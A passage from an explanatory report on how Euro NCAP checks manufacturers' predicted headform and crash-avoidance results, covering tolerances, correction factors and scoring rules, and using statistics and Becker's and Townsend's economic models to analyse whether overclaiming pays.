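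Manufacturers can send representatives to the tests and ask the laboratory to change how it has set up the car, but they mustn't make changes that would affect the result. If staff suspect interference, they warn the representative. If it happens again, they tell the representative to leave, and they inform Euro NCAP's secretary general, who may bar the representative from future tests.

### When a result counts as a match

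Euro NCAP allows a tolerance of 2 km/h on impact speed and 10 per cent on HIC15, the head injury value. The speeds in this table are for a car approaching a stationary motorcycle at 60 km/h. The HIC15 limits apply to every headform point and are rounded to whole numbers.

| Predicted colour | Impact speed in that band (km/h) | Speed accepted as a match (km/h) | HIC15 in that band | HIC15 accepted as a match |
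|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 | below 2 | below 650 | below 722 |
| Yellow | above 0, up to 10 | above 0, up to 12 | 650 to below 1,000 | 591 to below 1,111 |
| Orange | above 10, up to 20 | above 8, up to 22 | 1,000 to below 1,350 | 909 to below 1,500 |
| Brown | above 20, up to 30 | above 18, up to 32 | 1,350 to below 1,700 | 1,227 to below 1,889 |
| Red | above 30 | not in the draw | 1,700 or more | 1,545 or more |

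The HIC15 tolerance is 10 per cent of the measured value. A reading of 1,100 matches a yellow prediction because subtracting 10 per cent gives 990, which is inside the yellow band.

If the result is outside the accepted range, Euro NCAP ignores the tolerance and uses the colour for the actual measurement. A point predicted yellow therefore stays yellow if it measures 1,105 but becomes orange if it measures 1,115.

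The same rule applies to results that are better than predicted. In the worked headform example, the laboratory measured 600 at one point predicted to be yellow. That value belongs in the green band, but it is within the tolerance for yellow, so the point stayed yellow. At another yellow point the laboratory measured 372, well outside the tolerance, so that point became green. Seven of the ten points kept their predicted colour and three moved to a better one.

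The accepted ranges overlap, so some readings match two predictions. For example, a reading of 1,050 matches both yellow and orange. These overlaps cover nearly three quarters of the range between 591 and 1,889, which gives the manufacturer some freedom to predict the better colour.

In crash avoidance tests, the tolerance applies only to impact speed. A car that hits the target at 1.5 km/h can still keep its green rating, but a warning fails if it comes 1.6 seconds before the expected collision instead of the required 1.7.

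### Paying for two more runs

If a car misses its predicted result in a crash-avoidance test without a robustness layer, the manufacturer may pay for two more runs, and the car must achieve the predicted result in both to pass. One cell can therefore take four runs: one with a layer, one without, and two at the manufacturer's expense.

The extra runs reduce the risk of failing by a much larger proportion for a reliable car than for an unreliable one. If a car achieves its prediction with probability *p* on each independent run, its chance of passing is *p* + (1 − *p*)*p*². The extra runs therefore cut the risk of failing from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent when *p* is 90 per cent, but only from 50 per cent to 37.5 per cent when *p* is 50 per cent. The manufacturer needs no extra runs after a pass, so a car that achieves its prediction only half the time still passes on the first run half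 the time.

In the headform test, the manufacturer has no general right to a retest. Euro NCAP (2023) allowed retests on windscreen glass, but only at points that the manufacturer had predicted green and that came out brown or red, at least three colours worse. The manufacturer could then pay for two more strikes, but had to supply data from at least three impacts at the same location to show that the result was atypical. If two of the three verification results had the same colour, the point took that colour. If all three differed, the original result stood. This rule covered only the 2023 and 2024 assessment years. Under the 2026 protocol, the secretariat considers tests on glass case by case and has no set definition of an atypical result.

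### How repeatable the tests are

Euro NCAP justifies both tolerances by pointing out that results can vary between laboratories, manufacturers' own tests and simulations, but it gives no measurements to support either the 2 km/h or the 10 per cent. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has adopted the same 10 per cent tolerance for its own headform checks, which its *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) describes as consistent with Euro NCAP's procedure. NHTSA had planned to start with model year 2026 but postponed the change by one model year (NHTSA, 2025).

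Two laboratories can both follow the headform test procedure and still get different results. The headform must hit the car at 11.1 m/s, give or take 0.2 m/s. If the bonnet behaves like a simple spring, HIC15 rises with speed to the power of 2.5, so an error of 0.2 m/s changes it by about 4.5 per cent. Laboratories at opposite ends of the permitted range would get results about 9 per cent apart. The impact angle may also vary by 2 degrees and the aim by 10 mm, and no two bonnets are exactly alike, so a tolerance of 10 per cent doesn't look generous for comparing two laboratories.

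*An Examination of the Factors that Affect Testing Variation* (2012) treats some variation as inherent in both the equipment and the method of headform testing, and recommends that laboratories try to reduce it. Results may also vary with how a laboratory defines the point of impact. On a curved bonnet, the headform may first touch the surface some distance from the spot in line with its centre. In its proposal for a federal standard on pedestrian head protection, NHTSA (2024) compared two ways of defining the point. The choice of method moved the impact location on five of the six vehicles it tested, by as much as 46 mm on one. HIC values were lower further from the reinforced edge of the bonnet. A manufacturer that doesn't follow Euro NCAP's aiming rules exactly could therefore make an honest prediction for the wrong spot.

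Results on windscreen glass can vary far more than the tolerance allows. The 2023 retest rule applied to points that were predicted green (below 650) but measured at least 1,350, more than twice the green limit. Euro NCAP evidently thought such a result could be a fluke.

NHTSA's *Pedestrian safety FlexPLI round robin testing* (2013) provides some direct evidence for leg tests. It covers tests of three vehicles using three copies of the same type of artificial leg. NHTSA reported good repeatability, but the finding doesn't apply to the headform tolerance, and Euro NCAP has since moved to a newer legform.

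Euro NCAP could better support the two tolerances if several laboratories struck the same points on identical cars and repeated the same braking tests. It could then estimate how often an accurate prediction fails by chance.

### Leg tests without predictions

In the leg tests, the laboratory strikes every second point, starting from one of two possible points, instead of checking predictions. It gives each untested point the worse of the results next to it. It applies the results to the other side of the car unless the manufacturer has identified points where the two sides differ.

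Euro NCAP gives an example for the upper-leg test with nine test points across the car. The laboratory tests the centre, which scores 0.74 out of 1, the second point outward, which scores 0, and the fourth, which scores 1. The first and third points are untested and next to the point that scored 0, so they also score 0. The same scores apply to the other side of the car, which gives a total of 2.74 out of 9, or 30 per cent. If Euro NCAP gave each untested point the average of its two neighbours, the car would earn about 50 per cent.

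The lower-leg test applies the rule separately to the thigh bone and to the knee and shin, so an untested point can get its thigh score from one neighbour and its knee score from the other.

A manufacturer that thinks an untested point deserves a better score can pay to have it tested. It must nominate these points for both possible starting points before the secretariat chooses one, so it doesn't know which half of the points the laboratory will test anyway.

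In the upper-leg test, the laboratory can copy a result to a neighbouring or mirrored point only if the calculated impact energies differ by no more than 10 per cent. Otherwise, it has to test the point.

This method leaves the manufacturer with no prediction to inflate, and each point has about an even chance of being tested. But one weak spot can lower the scores of sound points on either side of it. Testing every second point in both directions on a 270-point bonnet grid would also take nearly 70 headform strikes instead of ten.

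## Turning mismatches into a score

Euro NCAP has two rules for test results that don't match a manufacturer's predictions. In the headform test, it scales the whole prediction up or down according to the results at the tested points. In crash avoidance, it counts the failed tests in each scenario and reduces that scenario's score, sometimes to zero. The crash-avoidance rule is new in the 2026 protocols. Before then, Euro NCAP scaled some AEB predictions much as it scales headform predictions.

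### The headform correction factor

Headform points earn the same credit for each colour as Standard Range cells, from 1 for green to 0 for red. After the verification tests, Euro NCAP adds up what the tested points actually scored and divides the total by what the manufacturer predicted for the same points:

correction factor = tested score / predicted score

Euro NCAP then multiplies the manufacturer's predicted score for the grid by this factor. If the tested points scored 10 per cent less than predicted, it takes 10 per cent off the whole prediction. Statisticians call this ratio estimation. The method depends on choosing the tested points at random, because otherwise there would be no reason to expect the untested points to be wrong by about the same proportion as the tested ones.

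The factor doesn't apply to default red points, blue points or protective A-pillars, which have no ordinary prediction.

### Euro NCAP's worked example

Euro NCAP's example begins with the 237 ordinary predictions on the car's grid. The 63 green points contribute 63 to the predicted score, the 98 yellow points 73.5, the 34 orange points 17 and the three brown points 0.75. The 39 red points add nothing, so the predicted score is 154.25. The laboratory ran ten verification tests:

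| Grid point | Predicted colour | Measured HIC15 | Colour after the test | Predicted score | Tested score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,2 | Green | 541 | Green | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8,-4 | Green | 559 | Green | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,1 | Yellow | 600 | Yellow (within tolerance) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4,-5 | Yellow | 751 | Yellow | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1,-1 | Yellow | 814 | Yellow | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 14,-1 | Yellow | 372 | Green | 0.75 | 1.00 |
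| 15,5 | Yellow | 348 | Green | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2,5 | Orange | 768 | Yellow | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 12,-6 | Red | 2,783 | Red | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 13,7 | Red | 9,999 | Red | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Total | | | | 6.25 | 7.00 |

The correction factor is 7.00 / 6.25 = 1.12, which raises the predicted score from 154.25 to 172.76.

The separately tested points add 15.5. The laboratory struck one blue point and measured an HIC15 of 1,200, which is orange and scores 0.5. Euro NCAP gave the other two blue points the same score, for a total of 1.5. The remaining 14 came from eight points on the A-pillars, which Euro NCAP scores on a different scale. A pillar point scores 1 if HIC15 stays below 1,000 at 20 km/h, and 2 or 3 if it stays below 1,700 at 30 or 40 km/h respectively. One test at 20 km/h earned two of these points a score of 1 each, and one test at 30 km/h earned the other six a score of 2 each.

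The total is 172.76 + 15.5 = 188.26. Euro NCAP divides this by the 259 points on the grid to get 72.687 per cent, so the car earns 7.269 of the 10 points available for head impacts.

Without the correction, the car would have scored 6.55. The three tests that came out one colour better than predicted therefore added 0.71, or about 0.24 each, which is as much as changing the colour of about 25 points on the grid would have added.

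Because the factor multiplies the whole prediction, it raises even the score of green points, which are already at the maximum. In the example, the factor of 1.12 raises the combined score of the 63 green points from 63 to 70.56, which is about two fifths of the total gain. Euro NCAP caps only the final score, at 100 per cent. Points predicted red stay at zero whatever the factor is, so if a tested red point turns out to be yellow, only the scores of points predicted to be other colours go up.

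### The acceptance window

Euro NCAP accepts the manufacturer's data only if the correction factor is between 0.85 and 1.15. If the factor falls outside this range, Euro NCAP investigates the cause and the secretariat decides how to proceed. The protocol doesn't list the options, so a manufacturer can't tell in advance whether it could submit new predictions, would need more tests, or would have to fall back on the 2011 procedure.

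In the worked example, the manufacturer could be wrong about three of the eight points not predicted red and still have its data accepted. If those three had each tested one colour worse than predicted and the other seven points in the sample had matched, the tested score would be 5.50 and the factor would be 5.50 / 6.25 = 0.88, which is within the window. The car would then earn 5.84 points instead of the predicted 6.55. With four such points, the factor would be 5.25 / 6.25 = 0.84, and Euro NCAP would investigate.

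One large error can have the same effect as four small ones. If one of the two green points had come out red and everything else had matched, the factor would again be 0.84. With twenty tests in the same proportions, the same error would give a factor of 0.92, which is inside the window.

Errors in opposite directions cancel out. In the same sample, four of the yellow points could come out green while the two green points, the fifth yellow point and the orange point each came out one colour worse. All eight predictions that could earn credit would be wrong, but the factor would be exactly 1. The factor therefore shows whether the predictions were too high or too low overall, but it is a poor guide to how accurate they were at individual points.

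The window also allows more errors on a car with a higher predicted score, because each lost colour is a smaller share of the total. In an example in ANCAP's *Assessment Protocol Vulnerable Road User Protection* (2023), the ten tested points had a predicted score of 7.00 instead of 6.25. If four of them had come out one colour worse, the factor would still have been 0.857. Only two did. A green point measured 801 and became yellow, and an orange point measured 1,558 and became brown. The resulting factor of 0.929 reduced the car's headform score from 11.35 to 10.55 out of 18.

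The upper limit applies to manufacturers that predict too cautiously. In Euro NCAP's example, if one more point had scored a colour better than predicted, the factor would have risen from 1.12 to 1.16 and led to an investigation. Euro NCAP doesn't explain the limit, but a prediction that is far too low is also a sign that the manufacturer's simulation or test method is unreliable. Without a limit, a cautious prediction and a lucky draw could produce a large bonus.

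### How the window narrowed

ANCAP's protocol of November 2017, for use in 2018, allowed a wider range of factors, from 0.75 to 1.25. Under that rule, ANCAP would still have accepted the data if six of the eight points that could get worse in Euro NCAP's sample had come out one colour worse than predicted, because the factor would have been 0.76.

By January 2023, ANCAP had narrowed the window to between 0.85 and 1.15, the range that Euro NCAP uses in 2026. A likely date for the change is February 2019, when ANCAP amended the section that sets the window. ANCAP's list of earlier versions describes that amendment as concerning the "application of correction factor", but doesn't give the old and new limits. ANCAP usually follows Euro NCAP, so Euro NCAP probably made the same change at about that time or earlier.

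ANCAP also changed which points it scaled. In its 2017 example, 15 of the 195 grid points were green by default, and ANCAP gave them full credit whatever the verification tests showed. It applied the correction factor of 1.033, calculated from 15 tests, only to the 150 points with ordinary predictions. In the 2023 example, ANCAP scaled every green point, so bad test results at some points reduced the credit for all of them. Euro NCAP's 2026 rule works the same way, applying the correction factor even to the green windscreen points that it mostly leaves out of the draw.

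Over the same period, the correction factor came to affect a smaller share of the total because head impacts were worth fewer points. They accounted for 24 of ANCAP's 36 points for impacts with pedestrians in 2017, but 18 of 36 for pedestrians and cyclists in 2023.

### The 2026 rule for crash avoidance

In crash avoidance, each verification test is simply a pass or a fail, after any allowance for tolerance and extra runs. Euro NCAP first calculates what the predictions would earn in a scenario. For the Standard Range, it averages the scores of the cells and multiplies the average by the points available. It then awards a percentage of that result, which depends on how many tests the car failed and whether the manufacturer used virtual testing:

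| Tests run | Virtual testing, 1 failed | Virtual testing, 2 failed | Virtual testing, 3 failed | Virtual testing, 4 failed | Self-claim, 1 failed | Self-claim, 2 or more failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 0% | – | 67% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% | – | – | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | – | – | – | 0% | – |

With virtual testing, the manufacturer keeps a share of the score equal to the share of tests the car passed. With self-claims, the same rule applies if the car fails only one of at least three tests, but two failures reduce the score for that range to zero. The Extended Range normally has only two tests, so a single failure there reduces a self-claimed score to zero.

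Virtual testing makes the most difference to a manufacturer's score in the two junction scenarios that have five Standard Range tests. After two failures in one of these scenarios, a manufacturer keeps 60 per cent of its score if it has simulations and nothing if it doesn't. In scenarios with three tests, the difference after two failures is 33 per cent of the score.

Euro NCAP (2025), the first version of this protocol, had the same percentages, but only for three to five tests in the Standard Range and two in the Extended Range. The July 2026 version adds the cases with fewer tests, presumably for when a manufacturer claims credit for too few cells to fill the normal sample. A manufacturer that claims only two Standard Range cells in a scenario would lose all credit for them if either failed.

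Euro NCAP also rounds the Extended Range result down to 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the points available, and lists no award below 50 per cent. A manufacturer that predicts red in just one cell therefore gets at most 75 per cent of the Extended Range points for that scenario.

A failed test in one scenario normally doesn't affect the scores of the others. One exception is when a simulation doesn't qualify. Euro NCAP then treats the whole cluster as self-claims, so the car can lose the whole score instead of part of it wherever it has failed two Standard Range tests or one of two Extended Range tests.

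The other exception applies to the easiest tests. A car is eligible for points in the frontal-collision assessment only if it completely avoids a stationary car at speeds up to 20 km/h, at every impact location in the Standard Range. A car that fails one of these tests could therefore lose far more than a third of one scenario's score.

### One scenario scored both ways

One cyclist scenario shows what these percentages mean in points. The test car drives straight ahead, and a cyclist comes out from behind parked vehicles on the near side. In the March 2025 version, Euro NCAP gave this scenario 2 points for the Standard Range, 0.25 for the Extended Range and 0.25 for robustness layers. The scenario has the usual three Standard Range tests and two Extended Range tests.

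Suppose the manufacturer's predictions are worth 1.75 points in the Standard Range and the full 0.25 in the Extended Range. Leaving the robustness points aside, the car would earn the following:

| Standard Range tests failed | Extended Range tests failed | Score with virtual testing | Score with self-claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.88 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
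| 1 | 1 | 1.30 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

After one Standard Range failure, the score for that range is the same whether or not the manufacturer used virtual testing. After a second failure, the manufacturer keeps 0.58 of its 1.75 points if it used virtual testing and none if it didn't.

The manufacturer may also lose the 0.25 robustness points, which require at least half of the available Standard Range score. One failure leaves 1.17 of the 2 points, which is enough, but two leave at most 0.58. After two failures, the manufacturer would lose the robustness points if Euro NCAP applies the threshold after the verification tests, whichever kind of prediction it supplied.

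### How Euro NCAP corrected AEB predictions before 2026

Euro NCAP's assessment protocol of December 2023 applied correction factors to manufacturers' AEB predictions only when the target car was stationary or moving at a steady speed. Euro NCAP may have scaled these predictions in the same way since it first collected them, in or before 2019.

Euro NCAP used the same formula as for the headform grid, with separate factors for automatic braking and for warnings. It applied the braking factor to both scenarios and the warning factor only to the one with a stationary target. The section on AEB set no acceptance window, so even a very low factor would only have reduced the score in proportion.

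In Euro NCAP's example, the manufacturer predicted 12 of the 14 sub-points for braking behind a stationary car, or 85.7 per cent. A braking factor of 1.02 raised this to 87.4 per cent. The same factor did not change the score for braking behind a moving car, because the prediction was already 100 per cent. The prediction for warnings was also 100 per cent, but the tests produced a factor of 0.95, so the car earned 0.475 of the 0.5 points available.

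These two factors affected only 2.5 of the 9 points for car-to-car AEB. When the test car turned across another car's path, Euro NCAP counted how many of nine speed combinations ended without a collision. It also scored each combination separately in the scenario with a crossing car. For the head-on scenarios, worth 1 point in total, it relied on a dossier from the manufacturer.

ANCAP collected AEB predictions for pedestrians and cyclists in 2017 and still did in 2023, but it used them only to spot differences from the test results. Euro NCAP probably did the same.

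The 2026 rule extended Euro NCAP's use of predictions, which now determine the starting score in every frontal scenario, including those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Each scenario has its own sample, so good results with a stationary car can no longer make up for bad results with a moving one. Under the new rule, the manufacturer gains nothing when the car does better than predicted.

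The new rule is much stricter about small errors, because Euro NCAP now deducts the same amount when a car just misses its predicted colour as when it doesn't brake at all. In the cyclist scenario, with 1.75 predicted Standard Range points, suppose the three tests cover two green cells and a yellow one. If one green cell comes out yellow and the other two cells match, the old formula would give a factor of 2.50 / 2.75 = 0.91 and leave the car with 1.59 points, while the 2026 rule leaves it with 1.17. If the green cell came out red instead, the old formula would leave 1.11 points, slightly less than the new rule does.

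Euro NCAP doesn't explain the change in the protocol. One likely reason is that three tests are too few for a useful correction factor, since one odd result could shift it a long way. Another may be that the old method lowered the score so little when a manufacturer's predictions were slightly too good. The difference between self-claims and virtual testing also gives manufacturers a new reason to invest in simulations.

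### What the public can see

For the headform test, Euro NCAP shows the protection at each grid point as a coloured area on an outline of the car's front. Its scoring rules don't require it to publish the correction factor, the ten individual results or the outcome of an investigation. They also set no penalty for an inaccurate prediction beyond the correction and whatever the secretariat decides when the factor is outside the window.

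If the published outline shows the predicted colours, a reader could estimate the factor by adding up the colours and comparing the total with the final score. The reader would also need to know which points the laboratory tested separately and what they scored. In the worked example, the colours and the separately tested points add up to 6.55 out of 10, while the car scored 7.27, so the factor must have been well above 1.

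This method can't recover the results of individual tests, and it wouldn't work for predictions that Euro NCAP rejected and replaced before publication. The scoring rules for frontal crash avoidance also don't require Euro NCAP to say how many verification tests a car failed. A low score in a scenario could mean that the manufacturer correctly predicted poor performance, or that it predicted excellent performance and the car failed the tests. Euro NCAP could publish the predicted and final scores side by side so that buyers and researchers can see which manufacturers' predictions are accurate.

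## What a small sample detects, and whether overclaiming pays

The verification tests are meant to estimate how far the manufacturer's predicted total is from the truth and to discourage overclaiming, which means predicting a better result than the manufacturer expects the test to show. Ten headform strikes estimate the error in the total fairly well, but they miss many individual false claims. Whether a manufacturer gains by overclaiming therefore depends less on how many false claims the laboratory finds than on the size of the penalty for each one it finds.

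### How accurate the correction factor is

The headform correction factor is a ratio estimate. Survey statisticians use this method when they have a cheap figure for every item and an accurate one for only a few. Here, the cheap figure is the predicted score *x* of each grid point, and the accurate one is the tested score *y*. The estimate is good if most points miss their predictions by about the same proportion. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error that comes from the luck of the draw, is approximately

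standard error of the factor ≈ √[(1 − *n*/*N*) × *s*²/*n*] / *x̄*

where *n* is the number of tests, *N* is the number of points with ordinary predictions, and *x̄* is the average predicted score of the tested points. The scatter *s*² is the sum of (*y* − factor × *x*)² over the tested points, divided by *n* − 1. If every point had beaten its prediction by exactly 12 per cent, the scatter would be zero and a single strike on a point not predicted red would give the right factor.

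In Euro NCAP's worked example, *n* is 10, *N* is 237 and *x̄* is 0.625. The squared differences add up to 0.140, so *s*² is 0.0156 and the standard error is about 0.062. A 95 per cent confidence interval around the factor of 1.12 runs from about 0.98 to 1.26, which puts the car's headform score between 6.4 and 8.1 out of 10. The interval includes a factor of 1, so the ten tests can't rule out that the predictions were accurate overall and the car gained its extra 0.71 points by luck. The formula is rough with so few tests. It also ignores the fact that tests were matched to predicted colours, and this matching probably makes the real error somewhat smaller.

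That is still much better than the laboratory could do without predictions. The ten tested scores average 0.70 but range from 0 to 1, so an estimate based on them alone would have a standard error of about 17 per cent, compared with 5.5 per cent for the ratio estimate. The laboratory would need roughly 70 strikes to do as well without predictions. Doubling the number of verification tests to twenty would reduce the standard error of the factor from 0.062 to about 0.043.

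The same figures give a rough estimate of how well the acceptance window works. If predictions are accurate overall and the factor varies by 0.062 from draw to draw, the measured factor should fall outside 0.85 to 1.15 for only one or two cars in a hundred. If the true factor is 0.90, because the manufacturer has inflated its total by about a ninth, the measured factor will fall below 0.85 about one time in five. At a true factor of 0.80, this rises to about four in five. The window therefore usually detects gross inflation but misses moderate inflation, which only the correction factor then adjusts for.

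### How many false claims the tests find

Call a cell false if the manufacturer has claimed a better colour for it than the car can achieve. If a share *f* of the eligible cells are false, a randomly chosen test has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on a true one. The chance that all *n* tests land on true cells is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one false cell is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| Share of cells that are false | 3 tests | 5 tests | 10 tests | 20 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
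|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% | 99% | 14 |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 299 |

When a small share of the claims is false, the number of tests needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false claim is about 3 divided by that share. The size of the grid hardly matters unless the sample covers a large part of it. For the same share, ten tests on a grid of 2,000 points would find false claims almost as often as ten tests on a grid of 200. Because the draw is random, it also makes no difference whether the false claims are scattered or all in one corner.

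The formula slightly understates the chance of detection, because the laboratory never draws the same point twice. With 24 false points out of 237, ten tests have a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one, compared with 65 per cent under the formula. The difference becomes large only when false claims are rare. With two false points out of 237, the laboratory would have to test 184 points for a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one.

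A sample with no failures is also weaker evidence than it looks. If all ten tests match the predictions, the result is still consistent, at the 95 per cent level, with up to 26 per cent of the predictions being false. If all three Standard Range tests in a typical crash-avoidance scenario match, the figure is 63 per cent, so a perfect result there is little evidence about the rest of that scenario's grid.

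The crash-avoidance tests are much more informative when taken together. A manufacturer that inflated 10 per cent of its Standard Range cells in every scenario would almost certainly fail at least one of the 79 tests. If all 79 passed, the share of false cells would probably be below 4 per cent. Euro NCAP makes little use of this combined evidence. If a manufacturer fails one test in each of ten scenarios, Euro NCAP deducts a share of the score ten times but deducts nothing further for the pattern across scenarios.

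### What a false claim earns

A false claim's discovery matters to the manufacturer only if the discovery changes the score. Suppose a scenario has 30 Standard Range cells and only two colours, as when the car turns across another vehicle's path. The car avoids the collision in 20 cells and hits the target in the other 10. An honest manufacturer claims 20 green cells and scores 20/30, or 66.7 per cent. A dishonest one claims 25, for a predicted score of 83.3 per cent.

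To keep the arithmetic simple, assume no tolerance, no measurement noise and no extra run after a failure, so that a true claim always passes and a false one always fails. The laboratory draws its tests from the 25 claimed cells, since it never tests red ones.

Under proportional scoring, the manufacturer's predicted score is multiplied by the share of tests passed. On average, 20 out of 25 tests pass, so the expected score, the average over all possible draws, is 0.8 × 83.3 = 66.7 per cent. Lying therefore neither raises nor lowers the score on average. This holds for any number of tests and any number of false cells. The headform correction factor and the crash-avoidance rule for manufacturers that use virtual testing both work this way.

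Euro NCAP's rule for self-claims reduces the score to zero after two failures. There are 2,300 ways to choose three of the 25 claimed cells for testing. In 1,140 of these samples no cell is false, and the manufacturer keeps its full score; in 950 one is false, and it keeps 67 per cent; in 210 two or three are false, and it keeps nothing. On average it keeps 77.2 per cent, so its expected score is 0.772 × 83.3 = 64.4 per cent, and overclaiming lowers its expected score by about 2 percentage points.

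With five tests, the manufacturer keeps 80 per cent after one failure and still loses everything after two. Two failures are much more likely in five tests than in three, so the expected score falls to 54.7 per cent. The next table shows the same calculation for other numbers of false claims.

| False cells claimed | Predicted score | Expected score, 3 tests | Expected score, 5 tests | Chance of no failure, 3 tests | Chance of no failure, 5 tests |
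|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 86% | 76% |
| 2 | 73.3% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 74% | 59% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 64.4% | 54.7% | 50% | 29% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 59.4% | 38.1% | 28% | 11% |

Even under the stricter rule, a manufacturer loses no points on average by making a single false claim, because one false cell can't cause two failures. With three tests under this rule, even a manufacturer that claims the entire grid loses only about 7 points on average and has a better than one in four chance of a perfect score.

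A pass-or-fail rule deters small exaggerations much more than large ones, even though small ones would mislead buyers less. Suppose instead that the scenario has five colours and the car is truly green in 20 cells and yellow in 10, for an honest score of 91.7 per cent. Claiming five of the yellow cells as green raises the predicted score by only 4.2 points, but a failed test lowers the score by as much as before. With three self-claimed tests, the expected score drops to 78.0 per cent. The manufacturer therefore risks nearly 14 points for a possible gain of 4, whereas the manufacturer that claimed five red cells as green risked about 2 for a possible gain of 17.

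### The correction factor as a fine

The economist Gary Becker provides a way to compare these rules. In his model, set out in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a person commits an offence if it offers a higher expected utility than other uses of the same time and resources. If the offence brings an income *Y*, the chance of conviction is *p* and the punishment is equivalent to a fine *F*, the expected utility is

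*p* × *U*(*Y* − *F*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*)

where *U* is the value the person attaches to each outcome. Raising either the chance of conviction or the fine makes the offence less attractive. For someone indifferent to risk, only the product *p* × *F* counts, so a rare but heavy fine deters as well as a frequent light one. The rare fine is cheaper, because catching offenders takes police and courts while a fine merely moves money from one person to another.

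The headform correction factor fits this model closely. A manufacturer that claims green for a red location on the grid adds one point to its predicted total. The laboratory tests ten of the 237 locations, so it has about a 1 in 24 chance of testing the false one. If it does, the tested score drops by one point, and applying the lower correction factor to the whole grid takes about 24 points off the total, assuming the tested locations have the same average prediction as the grid. The expected loss is therefore one point, which equals the point added by the false claim, so the expected gain is zero.

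This is why a sample of 4 per cent can remove the profit from false claims even though it rarely finds any particular one. But the expected fine only just equals the expected gain, so anything that lowers the chance of being caught, or makes the result of a test more lenient, makes overclaiming profitable.

### Claiming the tolerance in advance

The 10 per cent tolerance on HIC15 softens results in this way. Suppose a manufacturer knows from its own tests that a point measures 700, which is yellow and worth 0.75, since green ends at 650. Euro NCAP accepts any reading below 722 as a match for a green prediction, so the manufacturer can claim green. If the laboratory strikes the point and also measures 700, the tested score will be 1.00, the same as predicted. The correction factor doesn't change, and the manufacturer keeps a quarter of a point more than the measurement is worth.

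It can do the same just above the other colour boundaries, at values of 1,000 to 1,111, 1,350 to 1,500 and 1,700 to 1,889. If the values of a car's points were spread evenly between 650 and 1,889, the manufacturer could claim one colour better for about 42 per cent of them. A car with 259 grid points and 26 such claims would gain 6.5 grid points, or 0.25 of the 10 points for head impacts.

Measurement noise makes the trick less certain to work. If the laboratory happens to measure 730 at that point, the point becomes yellow and the correction factor falls, as it would for any other inflated claim. But the other readings still match, so the manufacturer gains on average. An honest competitor with an identical car gets a lower score because it predicted the colour it expected.

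The tolerance on impact speed gives crash avoidance the same weakness.

Asking for exact HIC15 values instead of colours wouldn't help much, since a manufacturer could declare 649 for a point that measures 700. It would be better to use the tolerance only to judge whether a prediction was reasonable, and to calculate the correction factor from the measured colours. Noise would then move some points up a colour and others down, and would mostly cancel out over the grid, while systematic overclaiming within the tolerance would lower the factor.

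### Two other places where overclaiming pays

In the Extended Range, overclaiming can raise a manufacturer's expected score because Euro NCAP rounds scores down. Suppose the range has 20 cells and the car fails in one of them. An honest manufacturer's score of 95 per cent is rounded down to 75. If the manufacturer instead claims that the car passes in all 20, there is a 10 per cent chance that the failed cell is among the two tested, in which case its self-claimed score falls to zero. Otherwise, it scores 100 per cent. The expected score is 90 per cent, 15 percentage points higher than the honest manufacturer's 75.

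The same holds for any Extended Range with more than eight cells. Few points are at stake, since the whole Extended Range is worth a tenth of the frontal-collision score. But the manufacturer can repeat the bet in every scenario where the car falls one cell short.

Thresholds can also make overclaiming worthwhile when it doesn't raise the expected score. In the two-colour example, suppose that an extra star required 70 per cent. The manufacturer would score 66.7 per cent if it were honest, and miss the star. If it added one false claim and the laboratory ran three tests, it would have an 86 per cent chance of getting the star, although its expected score would be the same.

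Becker's model covers such cases through the offender's attitude to risk. An offence that only breaks even on average attracts people who like risk and deters those who dislike it. A firm just below a threshold acts as if it likes risk, whatever its usual attitude, because it has little to lose from a lower score and much to gain from a slightly higher one.

Becker shows that, for people who prefer risk, a higher chance of conviction deters more than a proportionally heavier punishment. A rating body would do the equivalent by adding tests in scenarios where a car's predicted score lies just above a threshold, instead of increasing the penalty for a failed test.

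### Which claims to check

A rating body can run fewer tests by not checking claims that nobody has a reason to fake. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied a similar problem in finance. A firm knows how much its project has earned, but an outside investor can find out only through a costly audit. They agree beforehand which results will lead to an audit and how much the firm will pay in each case.

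If the agreement can't leave audits to chance, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The firm pays a set amount and is audited only if its result is so poor that it asks to pay less. It has no reason to overstate its earnings, because that wouldn't lower its payment, and it can't profit from understating them, because the audit would reveal the truth. Townsend finds the same pattern in insurance, where policyholders bear small losses themselves and the insurer examines a loss only when someone files a claim.

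Manufacturers want their cars to rate well, so good predicted results are more suspicious than bad ones. The random draw for crash-avoidance tests follows this logic by leaving out red cells, where the manufacturer predicts a poor result.

Under Townsend's basic contract, the laboratory would have to verify every claim that earns credit, which would mean testing most of the grid. But Townsend also shows that random verification can leave one side better off than this rule does, without making the other worse off. His model assumes that an audit always reveals the exact truth, but a headform strike doesn't. This difference matters when a rating body considers adding punishments.

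### An inspection game

In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) trace the mathematical study of inspections to arms control and disarmament problems in the 1960s, and treat inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. Unlike the thing measured in an ordinary statistical test, a manufacturer can react to the choice of sample by making false claims wherever it thinks the laboratory won't look.

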